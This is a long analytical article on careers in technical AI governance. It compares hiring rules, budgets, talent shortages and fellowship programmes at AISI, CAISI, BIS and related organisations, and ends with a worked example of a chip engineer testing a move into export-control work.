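The adverts for AISI's research engineer, CAISSI's member of technical staff and BIS's computer engineer differ most in how much a degree matters. The table also draws on AISI's general description of its hiring process in *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

| | AISI | CAISSI | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | None required | Doesn't count towards qualifying | Engineering, or one of several equivalents |
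| Required experience | Python; data, machine-learning or web engineering; work in a research team | A year of AI research or software building at a suitable level | A year of evaluating technology for vulnerabilities and risks |
| Preferred | Training or testing frontier models; expertise in a field such as criminology or economics | No separate list | No separate list |
| Application | CV and short statement | Two-page résumé and questionnaire | Two-page résumé, questionnaire and proof of education |
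| Selection | One or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, then two to four interviews | Staff check the résumé against the minimum and pass on everyone who meets it | Online test, for which applicants should allow three hours |

Applicants can easily mistake the AI Security Institute's preferences for requirements. A web developer who writes good Python and can follow recent machine-learning papers could meet the technical minimum without having trained a model, but would also need some understanding of AI's effects on society. Four of the eight assessment areas in the institute's *Software Engineer* advert concern communication, teamwork and getting on with people.

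A doctorate alone doesn't qualify an applicant for a job at CAISSI, but the work done for it might. NIST gives credit for unpaid experience if the résumé shows the dates and hours worked. Reviewers ignore anything after the second page, so an academic with a long CV has to cut it to the parts that prove a year of relevant work. For the higher of the two grades, that year must include leading technical teams. Every applicant also has to show customer service experience, because CAISSI hires its researchers under the federal category for IT specialists.

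This first screen at CAISI only checks whether a résumé contains the right evidence. NIST doesn't rank the people who pass, so the hiring manager has to tell an excellent engineer from an adequate one. NIST also invites applicants to answer four questions in writing. It doesn't score the answers, but applicants must certify that they wrote them without AI. AISI allows applicants to use AI as long as what they write is true and comes from their own experience.

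The degree rule at BIS could exclude people whom AISI would want. A self-taught security researcher would need another qualification on BIS's list, such as having passed a professional engineering exam and having a sound knowledge of the underlying science. Even a computer science graduate normally needs a year of engineering experience supervised by a professional. Applicants then take an online test of technical competence, strategic thinking, technical credibility and communication. The vacancy was open for one week in May, and only to people already in federal service or recently displaced from it.

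The EU AI Office uses the EU's general multiple-choice test for contract staff. Candidates can register first and take it later if the office considers them a good match. The test isn't specific to AI, so interviewers have to judge most of a candidate's technical skill. In 2024 the office asked technology specialists for a master's degree and at least a year's technical experience. The 2026 call requires neither, though it still requires a degree and a minimum period of experience for legal officers.

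### Nationality and clearance

AISI can sponsor visas for foreign engineers and researchers, but its policy and operations staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Even for engineers, AISI strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check. Eligibility usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, so an engineer who has just arrived may be at a disadvantage. The highest level of vetting usually requires ten years' residence.

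American clearance rules can exclude even citizens. BIS's engineers have to be able to obtain a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material. For one cyber post at CAISI, NIST required applicants to hold such a clearance already. An employer has to sponsor a clearance, so a post like that is mostly open to people from the government, the armed forces and their contractors.

### Class approvals in Britain

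British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, but the law allows exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this hiring, that the specialists it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. AISI's parent department argued that the institute had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

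The commission responded with "class approvals", in which it approves a type of appointment in advance and the department can then appoint several people without asking about each one. AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had appointed. The commission began with a small number of posts and allowed more as AISI's reports improved. It has since extended the method to other organisations.

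The Civil Service Commission also publishes the more senior appointments. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 33 people appointed across government from April to October 2025. AISI appointed 15 of them, each for 24 months, including the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer and several engineers.

The other 18 were secondments, in which people work temporarily for the government and normally have a job to return to. This arrangement gave AISI's appointees no such guarantee. Their approvals will run out between about April and October 2027, unless they move to other terms first. If many of them had to leave, AISI could lose much of its senior expertise within a few months.

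AISI advertises many jobs publicly, but a class approval lets it appoint someone without an open competition. The published list of these appointments shows who got each job, but not who else was considered or how they compared. It omits people whose names are confidential and everyone below the senior pay band, so it doesn't show how many people AISI has hired this way.

It is unclear how much time the method saves, because the commission's account gives no hiring times from before or after the change. The main testimony comes from Jade Leung, who credited the process with letting AISI compete for "globally sought-after talent", but she was helping to run the institute at the time and had good reason to view the process favourably. Still, AISI did build a team of more than 100 technical staff within a few years, which would have been hard if every candidate had waited months for an answer.

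The trade-off seems reasonable for an institute that had to start testing almost at once. It is harder to defend for work that will continue for years, such as running the testing team. AISI could fill that job quickly and then hold an open competition before the two years ended, which would give outsiders a chance to apply and the winner more job security.

### Faster hiring in the United States

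The usual US federal hiring process takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI. Agencies can avoid it in several ways. CAISI and BIS both used one of these, "direct-hire authority", for the posts compared above. NIST can use it where there is a severe shortage of candidates. Direct hiring skips the ranking of applicants and the usual preference for military veterans. This saves time but removes checks on favouritism and on how agencies treat veterans.

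Direct hiring doesn't make the job secure. NIST can extend the CAISI appointment for up to four years without a new competition. It may first require a one-year trial, after which it dismisses the employee unless someone certifies in writing that keeping them serves the public interest. That decision depends on the agency's needs as well as the employee's performance, so an employee who does good work may still be dismissed.

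The nearest equivalent to AISI's class approvals is the US Tech Force, which OPM started in December 2025 to bring technologists into government. Its fellows join under "Schedule A", which lets agencies hire without the normal competition. At the Commerce Department, the parent of CAISI and BIS, fellowships last up to two years, can be extended to four, and carry no right to a job afterwards (the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026)). Candidates take a standard coding or technical test, then pass a résumé review and interviews. Veterans still get preference. Fortune (2025) reported expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000.

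Technology companies can also nominate their own employees, who apply through adverts that don't appear in public searches. The companies taking part include OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Employees on leave can keep pay they have already been promised, such as shares they will receive later, which makes a government salary easier to accept. But fellows aren't allowed to work on matters that directly affect their own or their employer's finances. This rule may be most restrictive for the people with the most relevant experience. For example, an engineer on leave from Nvidia could hardly help write chip export rules, and one from OpenAI could hardly judge OpenAI's models.

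OPM aimed to hire 1,000 fellows a year but had hired roughly 200 when it described the programme in 2026. The programme is also only partly about AI governance. LawAI points out that most of the proposed projects concern modernising the government's own computer systems, though it thinks model testing would fit well.

Security vetting takes an average new hire two to six months or more, according to LawAI, and quicker hiring doesn't shorten it. LawAI recommends interim clearances, which let people start work while investigators finish their checks. Agencies can already grant these but do so unevenly, perhaps because they overestimate how often people with interim clearances later fail the full vetting. Without one, a candidate could pass every hiring test in a few weeks and still wait half a year to see the material the job is about.

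## How scarce these specialists are

80,000 Hours says technical AI governance has "far more roles open than people qualified to fill them". Yet in autumn 2026 CAISSI had no vacancies and AISI advertised only a few. Both can be true, because people use the word "shortage" for several problems.

### Four problems with one name

| Problem | Evidence that would show it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
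| Work that needs doing but has no funded post | An agency's duties, with costs, compared with its budget | Money |
| Funded posts left vacant | How many posts are vacant, for how long, and whether a hiring freeze explains it | Faster hiring, or an end to the freeze |
| Many applicants, few of them qualified | The share who pass a skills test, and how often employers readvertise | Training |
| Qualified people who choose better pay | Job offers they decline, and where departing staff go | Higher pay or better terms |

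Someone planning to spend two years retraining should care which of these is the problem. If agencies have duties but no budget for them, more graduates would only mean more people competing for the same jobs.

The evidence is often ambiguous. For example, some candidates for the EU AI Office took other jobs while they waited for an answer. Low pay could be the reason, but they might have accepted the office's salary if the offer had come within three weeks.

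Vacancy figures can also mislead, because an agency can reduce its vacancies by cutting posts, without hiring anyone. In 2025 the cybersecurity and privacy programme at NIST had 216 posts but staff time equal to only 179 full-time employees, a gap of 17%. For 2026 NIST planned on 199 posts and the equivalent of 186 full-time employees, a gap of 7%. Most of the planned improvement came from cutting 17 posts, and the rest from extra staff time.

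### Testing the claim by 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours says it based its guide on an in-depth investigation and mentions conversations with several experts, but it doesn't say how many roles are open, how many people apply or how many applicants it considers qualified. People who hire for these jobs know whether good candidates are hard to find, so their impressions are some evidence. But they may remember the post they couldn't fill better than the good candidates they turned away, and some may call a role "open" when they would like another colleague but have no money to hire one.

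According to the guide, a computer science degree is often enough, and universities award many of them. The claim that these specialists are scarce is more believable for people who combine a technical background with an understanding of government. The experts told 80,000 Hours that being a "bridge" between the two was one of the most useful skills.

Applicant numbers would be a better test. The US Tech Force, the federal programme for technologists, received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The programme planned cohorts of 1,000, so there were about 35 expressions of interest for each place. Most were presumably from general technologists, and expressing interest takes much less effort than applying. Still, if one in a hundred could do technical governance work, that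 would be 350 people, more than ten times CAISI's staff.

Despite all that interest, the programme had hired only about 200 fellows when OPM described it in 2026. Few candidates may have been good enough, vetting may have been slow, or agencies, which have to pay the fellows' salaries themselves, may have lacked the money. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, seems to consider money part of the problem, since it wants Congress to spend $50 million on covering a third of each salary.

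Even a governance fellowship's ratio of applicants to places could hide a shortage, because the same people apply to several employers. If five employers have ten posts each and the same 30 qualified people apply to all five, each employer will see three qualified applicants per place and conclude that there is no shortage, yet 20 of the 50 posts will stay vacant. A fellowship with 70 applicants per place could also struggle to fill its places if only 1% of the applicants were qualified.

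The Tech Force figures show that many people are interested in technical government work, but they don't refute 80,000 Hours' claim. To support that claim, 80,000 Hours would need to count the qualified people across many employers, including each person only once, and compare the total with the number of funded vacancies.

### What CAISSI's budget can pay for

The best public evidence on unfunded work is a 2026 estimate of CAISI's costs by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP listed the tasks the Trump administration had given the centre and estimated the staff and other resources each would need. It put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimated that a limited programme would cost $26 million a year and a full one $84 million.

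IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, the federal cap in 2025, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, which comes to about $350,000 per employee. It then added 10% for other overheads, and a further 10% of that total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Every dollar spent on staff therefore adds about 30 cents of other costs. The table applies these assumptions to several budgets.

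| Annual budget | Staff at $350,000 each | Staff after the other costs |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million: Congress's 2026 funding alone | 29 | 22 |
| $15 million: 2026 funding with the loan | 43 | 33 |
| $26 million: limited programme | 74 | 57 |
| $84 million: full programme | 240 | 185 |

IFP allows for one support employee to every six to ten technical ones, so a staff of 185 would include roughly 160 to 170 specialists. The estimate is rough because IFP used the same salary for everyone, which it acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

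The America First Policy Institute says the centre has 20 to 30 full-time employees and "more missions than people". If $15 million could pay for 33 employees, the centre had at most about 13 funded vacancies. The full programme would need another 152 posts, which the centre can't fill until someone pays for them, so funding limits its hiring before the supply of specialists does.

The loan covered only the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, the second of which ended on 30 September 2026. On $10 million alone, the centre could afford about 22 people, close to the number it already has. That may help explain why none of its teams was hiring that day.

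IFP wants the centre to grow, and it estimated the cost of every task, whether or not the task was worth doing. The limited programme would still test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, but it would drop many secondary tasks, such as AI hackathons. A sceptic could reasonably say that CAISI needs only $26 million and that the rest is optional. AISI's staff of about 200 makes the larger figure look realistic, but it isn't independent evidence because IFP used AISI as a benchmark.

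The estimate may be too low in one respect. IFP expects that tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, which would free the engineers for other work. If AISI's experience with its hardest network is typical, tests need major updates much sooner, and CAISSI would need to keep its test builders.

### How much Congress is willing to pay

The administration asked for $28.0 million for the centre in 2027, up from $11.0 million, while proposing a 14% cut to funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). By IFP's method, the centre's $28.0 million would pay for about 62 people. IFP suggests that NIST could also move money to the centre from its other work. The full programme needs $69 million, about 8% of what the laboratories received in 2026.

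*Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that in June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. If the cap survives, it could limit hiring even after Congress provides more money.

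The Senate's 2027 spending bill includes $414.2 million for BIS, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Congress had still not settled the budget in the autumn, and stopgap funding was due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. If BIS receives that much, a lack of chip engineers there would be harder to blame on money alone, although the agency does far more than write chip rules.

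If Congress funded the full programme at once, CAISSI would have to hire about 160 more people, and a shortage of qualified candidates might well become the next limit. AISI's growth shows the task isn't hopeless, but AISI can recruit engineers from almost any country and had special permission to hire quickly. It argued that it needed this permission partly for speed, which suggests that slow government procedures were a large part of its difficulty in hiring.

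### New PhDs and federal job cuts

People who argue that governments lack technical talent often point to where new PhDs go. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) reported that less than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while over 65% went to companies and more than 25% to universities. Their source dates from 2017, years before governments set up institutes to test AI models, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

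A low percentage is also consistent with all four problems in the first table. Suppose 500 people earn AI doctorates in a year and five join the government. Agencies may have had only five suitable posts, or they may have made 50 offers, of which 45 were declined. We would need to know the number of offers to tell which. The figure also leaves out many people who could do the work, since AISI's research engineers and CAISSI's researchers don't need a doctorate.

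Reuel and colleagues also give an example of how missing expertise can cause harm. Engineers at the US aviation regulator didn't fully understand the flight-control software later implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. The software was wrongly classed as low-risk and wasn't examined more closely, though limited resources and industry pressure also contributed. The regulator did employ engineers, so a count of its technical staff would not have revealed the gap.

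More recently, the US government has itself cut technical jobs. By February 2025 it was aggressively reducing its cybersecurity staff (Morrone, 2025, *Cyber job cuts continue to cause chaos in D.C.*). NIST planned for 1,188 posts in its core measurement programme in 2026, down from 1,308 the year before. By June 2026 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, was preparing to hire again after a year of cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*).

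Cuts like these can make specialists scarcer in government and easier to find elsewhere. An auditing firm or think tank may be able to hire an experienced federal security engineer who would never have left voluntarily. The government could find it harder to get such people back, because job security was one of the few advantages a federal post had over a better-paid one. According to the America First Policy Institute, AI specialists joining the government may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. A higher salary wouldn't necessarily make up for that.

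### The scarcest specialties

80,000 Hours considers deep expertise in hardware and information security unusually valuable for governance, and it expects many new regulatory jobs concerned with hardware. This is a judgement by career advisers, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. If, for illustration, one engineer in 50 knows chip design well enough to help write an export rule, one in 20 of those can explain it clearly to an official, and half of those could get a security clearance, then only one engineer in 2,000 meets all three conditions.

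Hiring rules can shrink the pool further. For example, BIS's 2026 advert for a computer engineer was closed to people outside the federal workforce, so a good chip designer at Nvidia could not apply. If BIS received few strong applications, that would be weak evidence that the country has few suitable engineers.

Hardware security specialists who could design tamper-proof enclosures for verification are probably also rare, but few employers have jobs for them. A newcomer with the right skills might still spend a year looking for a funded position.

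Pay and long vacancies offer some evidence that senior evaluators are scarce. AISI offers its most senior scientist far higher pay than its director. IFP says CAISSI would have to pay senior researchers and team leads more than the normal federal cap. The EU AI Office's lead scientific adviser post was vacant for a long time, though slow procedures may explain part of that delay.

A shortage of senior people can also reduce the number of junior jobs. If one experienced evaluator can supervise four beginners, a team with two experienced evaluators can take on only eight beginners, even if it has money for 20. Beginners may then face strong competition even though employers are right that the field is short of talent.

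IFP's costing gives some idea of the skills a larger CAISI would need. It assigns $52 million to the centre's four main areas of work, including $24.6 million for building evaluations and standards. IFP thinks research on hidden backdoors and on attacks against models could employ many more people. It plans few posts for testing general abilities, because companies already do that well, and expects other agencies to supply much of the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

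### Whether AI tools reduce the need for people

AI tools can already do some of this work, particularly the coding, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data showed. An employer might now need fewer engineers to build a simulated network or clean a dataset.

METR and Epoch AI both tried AI models on work like their own and found that tasks requiring judgement were harder to hand over. Better models also create more work for evaluators. IFP notes that evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether a test was flawed. Software can help with the reading, but a person still has to judge what it finds.

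Employers may also respond to a shortage by checking AI systems less. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person involved in overseeing AI (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The official was talking about the department's own use of AI, but a regulator with too few evaluators could make the same choice. It would then have fewer vacancies but still need as much human judgement as before.

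Nobody seems to have measured the overall effect on hiring. A useful sign would be employers like AISI advertising fewer jobs for software engineers and more for people who can design a test or challenge its result. The evidence so far suggests that the ability to recognize a wrong result will keep its value longer than the ability to code.

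## Which backgrounds lead into the work and how people enter it

There seems to be no census of people who work in technical AI governance, but some employers publish staff biographies. The table below sorts ten of these by degree and earlier work. Four describe people from MIRI's technical governance team, including its former head. The other six are Epoch AI's biographies of Giles Edkins, Ben Cottier, Josh You, Aiden Ament, Tara Abrishami and Michelle Campeau.

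| | MIRI (4 people) | Epoch AI (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Computer science, physics, psychology and symbolic systems, one each | Mathematics, computer science or AI: 6 |
| Highest degree stated | Master's 1, bachelor's 3 | PhD 1, master's 2, first degree 3 |
| Work just before joining | AI safety research: 4 | Industry: 5; university research: 1 |
| Earlier job in government or policy | None mentioned | None mentioned |

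All four people at MIRI had been through the MATS training programme. Before that, David Abecassis was lead designer of the video game Teamfight Tactics. Aaron Scher finished a psychology degree in 2022 and joined the team in July 2024. He had about two years of experience, based on the dates in his biography. The other nine biographies don't give enough dates to calculate this.

So neither a PhD nor a previous policy job is necessary, but ten people are too few to show how common either is. Even in a random sample of ten, finding no former policy staff would be consistent with up to a quarter of the field having held such a job. These ten also aren't a random sample. Epoch's biographies of Yafah Edelman, Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Luke Emberson give no degree or earlier job. The four include its chief strategy officer and the head of its Insights team. An older page, Epoch AI's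 *Announcing Epoch*, lists Ho's degree, which is in physics. GovAI's *Team* lists its own staff by name and title only.

Staff lists also leave out everyone who applied and wasn't hired. If a team hires 6 of 90 mathematicians who apply and 1 of 10 psychologists, its staff list makes it look like a place for mathematicians, even though the psychologists had a better chance of being hired.

The people listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* are closer to entering the field. Of the 28 fellows, 11 have, or are studying for, a degree in computing, engineering, mathematics or a similar subject. This count leaves out an AI engineer whose biography mentions only a policy degree. Ten of the 18 ordinary fellows have such a background, but only one of the 10 senior fellows does, a Marine Corps pilot who studied systems engineering. Most of the other senior fellows had been officials, soldiers or diplomats.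 IAPS covers much policy work that isn't technical, so the difference may partly reflect what it looks for. The difference also fits the pay figures, since an engineer with 15 years' experience would give up far more salary than a student.

### What each background lacks

*Techies Wanted*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many technical people rule themselves out because they don't see themselves as political. It matches skills to areas of work, and the table includes some of its pairings. The last two columns are suggestions based on the tasks described in earlier sections.

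| Background | Work it suits | Usual missing piece | Quick way to fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Building evaluations | Linking a score to a real threat | Write a small test in Inspect and publish the transcripts and margin of error |
| Electrical engineering and chips | Export limits, location checks | What an exporter can measure and prove | Work out which products a proposed limit would miss |
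| Security and cryptography | Protecting weights, verification | How a training run is spread over many chips | Attack a published verification design and send its designers the result |
| Statistics | Trends, checking test results | Where the data came from | Reanalyse METR's or Epoch's data with one assumption changed |
| Physics | Estimating power use, designing sensors | Practical experience with AI models | Estimate a data centre's capacity, with a range, and compare it with Epoch's figure |
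| Public policy with technical training | Advising, drafting, standards | Recent hands-on work | Reproduce a published calculation, then use it to comment on a draft rule |

Specialists may fill quite basic gaps in policymakers' knowledge. *Techies Wanted* repeats a story about an influential policymaker who didn't know that fine-tuning a model takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train it. On learning this, the policymaker apparently came to favour restricting the release of some models' weights. The story is second-hand and doesn't show that the new opinion was right, but any machine-learning graduate could have supplied the fact.

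Employers differ in how much they care about formal credentials. A MIRI advertisement on Mokaru requires no degree and lists technical knowledge of AI chips among the backgrounds that most interest MIRI.

### Programmes for people changing career

Horizon and TechCongress place people in working policy offices for months or years, with pay close to a salary. The GovAI and IAPS programmes are easy to confuse with these, but they mostly offer three months on a project with a mentor, after which the fellow has to find a job.

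The terms of Horizon's 2027 round come from Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress publishes its pay in *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* and its experience requirement for 2026 in *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. The short fellowships' terms are in GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* and *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, and in IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*.

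| Programme | Dates | Pay | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, junior fellow | 6 months from summer 2027 | $78,000 base salary | Usually under 3 years' work and no PhD; think tanks only |
| Horizon, fellow | 12 months from summer 2027, renewable | $130,000 base salary | Usually 3 or more years' relevant work, or a PhD |
| Horizon, senior fellow | 12 months from summer 2027, renewable | $190,000 or more | Usually 12 or more years' work, with leadership |
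| TechCongress, senior fellow | January to December 2027 | $96,750 a year | US citizens and some people brought to the US as children; 8 years' work or postgraduate study in the 2026 round |
| GovAI, Washington | 18 January to 9 April 2027 | $21,000 | Right to work in the US |
| GovAI, London | Three months, summer 2026 | £12,000 | GovAI can sponsor a short visa |
| IAPS | 22 February to 14 May 2027 | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows | Remote work possible; no work visas |

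IAPS adds $3,000 for fellows who work in Washington or London. Horizon adds $17,000 in place of benefits, plus smaller sums for training and moving house. IAPS's lower stipend is $1,500 a week, equivalent to $78,000 a year.

IAPS expects to take up to 45 people. TechCongress, which also runs an early-career programme, placed 14 in 2025 and, according to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*, aimed to recruit 20 for 2026. TechCongress next opens applications in summer 2027 for a start in January 2028, according to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Horizon's process is also slow. People who applied by 30 August 2026 start work in summer 2027, after a part-time course and a search for a host office.

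GovAI's applied track may suit engineers who don't want to write a research paper. Its projects are proposed by partner organisations, which included AISI in summer 2026 (GovAI, *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*). MATS is more research-oriented, and its mentors include Epoch staff working on compute and hardware (MATS, *Yafah Edelman*). RAND's fixed-term residency pays a full salary but is meant for people who can already contribute to research and lead it.

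BlueDot Impact's Frontier AI Governance course is the smallest commitment. It takes six days full time, or longer alongside a job, according to 80,000 Hours. Admission is selective. Participants have enough time to learn the main debates and perhaps to find out whether the debates interest them.

### What happens to fellows afterwards

Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs, and that nearly all its fellows find a host office. IAPS and GovAI mostly give examples of successes. IAPS lists the organisations that hired its alumni, and GovAI mentions organisations that alumni founded, such as Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests for AI companies. More than half of IAPS's last cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks, which could be because their projects were going well or because they had no job to go to.

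Results from Horizon's other services suggest how much selection matters. Horizon says in a job advertisement (*Senior Program Associate*, MisuJob) that it has supported over 1,000 people through events, advice and headhunting, leading to "many dozens of job transitions". If that means about 100, there was about one transition for every ten people. Fellows get much more help than people who attend an event, but Horizon also chose them because they were likely to succeed.

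The best outside evidence is Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, which covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and IAPS. About 80% were still working in AI safety, mostly in nonprofits. About 11% had gone on to another fellowship, which Clay considers inefficient because none of the nine is meant to be much more senior than the others. A commenter replied that some people need six months rather than three to change career, and both views may be right. One fellowship sometimes isn't enough, so it helps applicants to have savings for more than three months.

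The 80% figure is rough, because Clay produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and without a formal definition of working in AI safety. The sample includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. If the 647 were two-thirds of all alumni, and only 40% of the missing third had stayed, the true rate would be 67%. Clay's data also can't be used to rank the programmes. After MATS, 6.9% did another fellowship, compared with 10.2% after GovAI, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

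As Clay acknowledges, none of this shows how much a fellowship itself helps people enter the field. A programme could measure this by also tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. If 80% of 45 fellows and 60% of 45 runners-up were in the field a year later, the estimated effect would be about 20 percentage points, give or take 18. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, an applicant can reasonably treat a fellowship as a paid trial with good contacts, but the 90% figure isn't a reliable guide to their own chance of a job.

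### A chip engineer's six months

Suppose an American engineer with five years at a chip company earns $200,000 and is considering a move into work on export rules. The engineer plans to test the move from March to August, starting with the cheapest tests.

Applications for IAPS's summer 2026 round closed on 2 February, according to Rutgers University. If the 2027 deadline is similar, the engineer will have to apply before the tests begin, but can withdraw later.

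In March, working in the evenings, the engineer picks a question that an official might face. Under its January 2026 policy, the US considers chip sales to China case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The engineer asks which of these two limits matters more to a Chinese company that wants to run a chatbot.

At 8 bits, a chip at the TPP limit performs 21,000 / 8 = 2,625 trillion operations a second. It can read 6.5 trillion bytes a second, so it can do about 404 operations for each byte it reads. Each weight takes up one byte and is used in about two operations for each user's next token. Arithmetic therefore becomes the bottleneck only when the chip serves about 200 users at once. With fewer users, raising the memory limit would make the company's chatbot faster, but raising the TPP limit would help almost not at all.

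This takes an afternoon, and it isn't yet worth publishing. It ignores the memory that each conversation needs, and it assumes the chip works alone, although a buyer can link several and share the reading between them. Five years of chip design help the engineer work out how much that changes the answer. The engineer should use only public datasheets, and check what their employment contract and export law allow them to publish.

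In April the engineer asks three people for criticism:

- a chip architect at another company, who can find technical mistakes
- a lawyer who prepares export licence applications, who knows how BIS reads the rule
- a congressional staffer or think-tank researcher who works on chip controls, who can say whether the answer would change anything.

Another good person to ask is Jason Li, who wrote Epoch AI's November 2026 report on comparing chips by memory and communication as well as speed. A short email with one specific question is more likely to get an answer than a request for general career advice.

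The engineer publishes the revised analysis in May and sends it to BIS if a relevant consultation is open. The engineer then decides whether to continue, using a rule written down in March. If none of the critics can name a decision the analysis would inform, even after a revision, the engineer turns down any fellowship and keeps the job. A technical mistake would count against continuing only if the engineer is unwilling to fix it. Enjoying the calculation but putting off the writing for weeks would also count against it, because many of these jobs are mostly writing.

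Job applications are a noisier test. Someone with a 10% chance of an interview from each application has a 35% chance of getting no interviews from ten.

If May goes well, the engineer takes three months' leave from June for a more practical project, such as renting a few chips in different cities and measuring how much the delays in a location check vary over a day. The engineer would give up $50,000 in pay. An IAPS fellowship in Washington would pay $21,000 at spring 2027 rates, reducing the loss to $29,000 before tax, plus any shares due in those months. Resigning in March would have doubled the $50,000 in lost pay.

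Taking leave is much better than resigning here, because the next step may not come for a long time. TechCongress has no places before January 2028, and its senior programme requires eight years of work or postgraduate study, so this engineer would probably have to join the early-career one. A Horizon fellowship would pay $70,000 a year less than the old job, not counting the benefits payment.

A chip engineer who enters the field might end up working on something other than chips. Giles Edkins worked on embedded graphics processors at Broadcom and now builds software for Epoch's AI benchmarks. Severin Field worked at Intel, then went through MATS and the IAPS fellowship, working on democratic oversight and self-improving AI. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are a reason to choose test projects that would interest people besides chip regulators.

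### How specialists lose their advantage

Someone hired for their knowledge of chips may spend three years writing memos while that knowledge goes out of date. The US chip rules show how quickly this happens. In 2022 training speed seemed to be what mattered, and an adviser who stopped following the engineering then would have had little reason to worry about the H20's fast memory. Reading papers helps, but it's easy to agree with a paper without fully understanding it. Reproducing one calculation or experiment every month or two is a better check, and a job that leaves no time for that is probably turning into ordinary policy work. Some people will be happy with that, but they will find it harder to go back to engineering.

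Good analysis that nobody uses is probably a more common waste. Before starting, the writer should be able to name an office that could use the result, the decision it faces and roughly when it will decide. A proposal that BIS count the memory bandwidth of linked chips together meets this test, even if BIS has good reasons to refuse, but a general claim that compute governance matters does not.

Naming a decision so precisely is risky because the rule may disappear. BIS dropped its limit on link speed after a year. An analyst who had learned only how to classify chips under that limit had to start again, while one who could calculate how link speed affects training could apply the same method to the next proposal. The engineer's memory calculation should also remain useful. If the US abandoned its chip controls, Epoch would still need to estimate how many users a Chinese data centre can serve,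 and a treaty inspector would need to know how much work a given number of chips could do.
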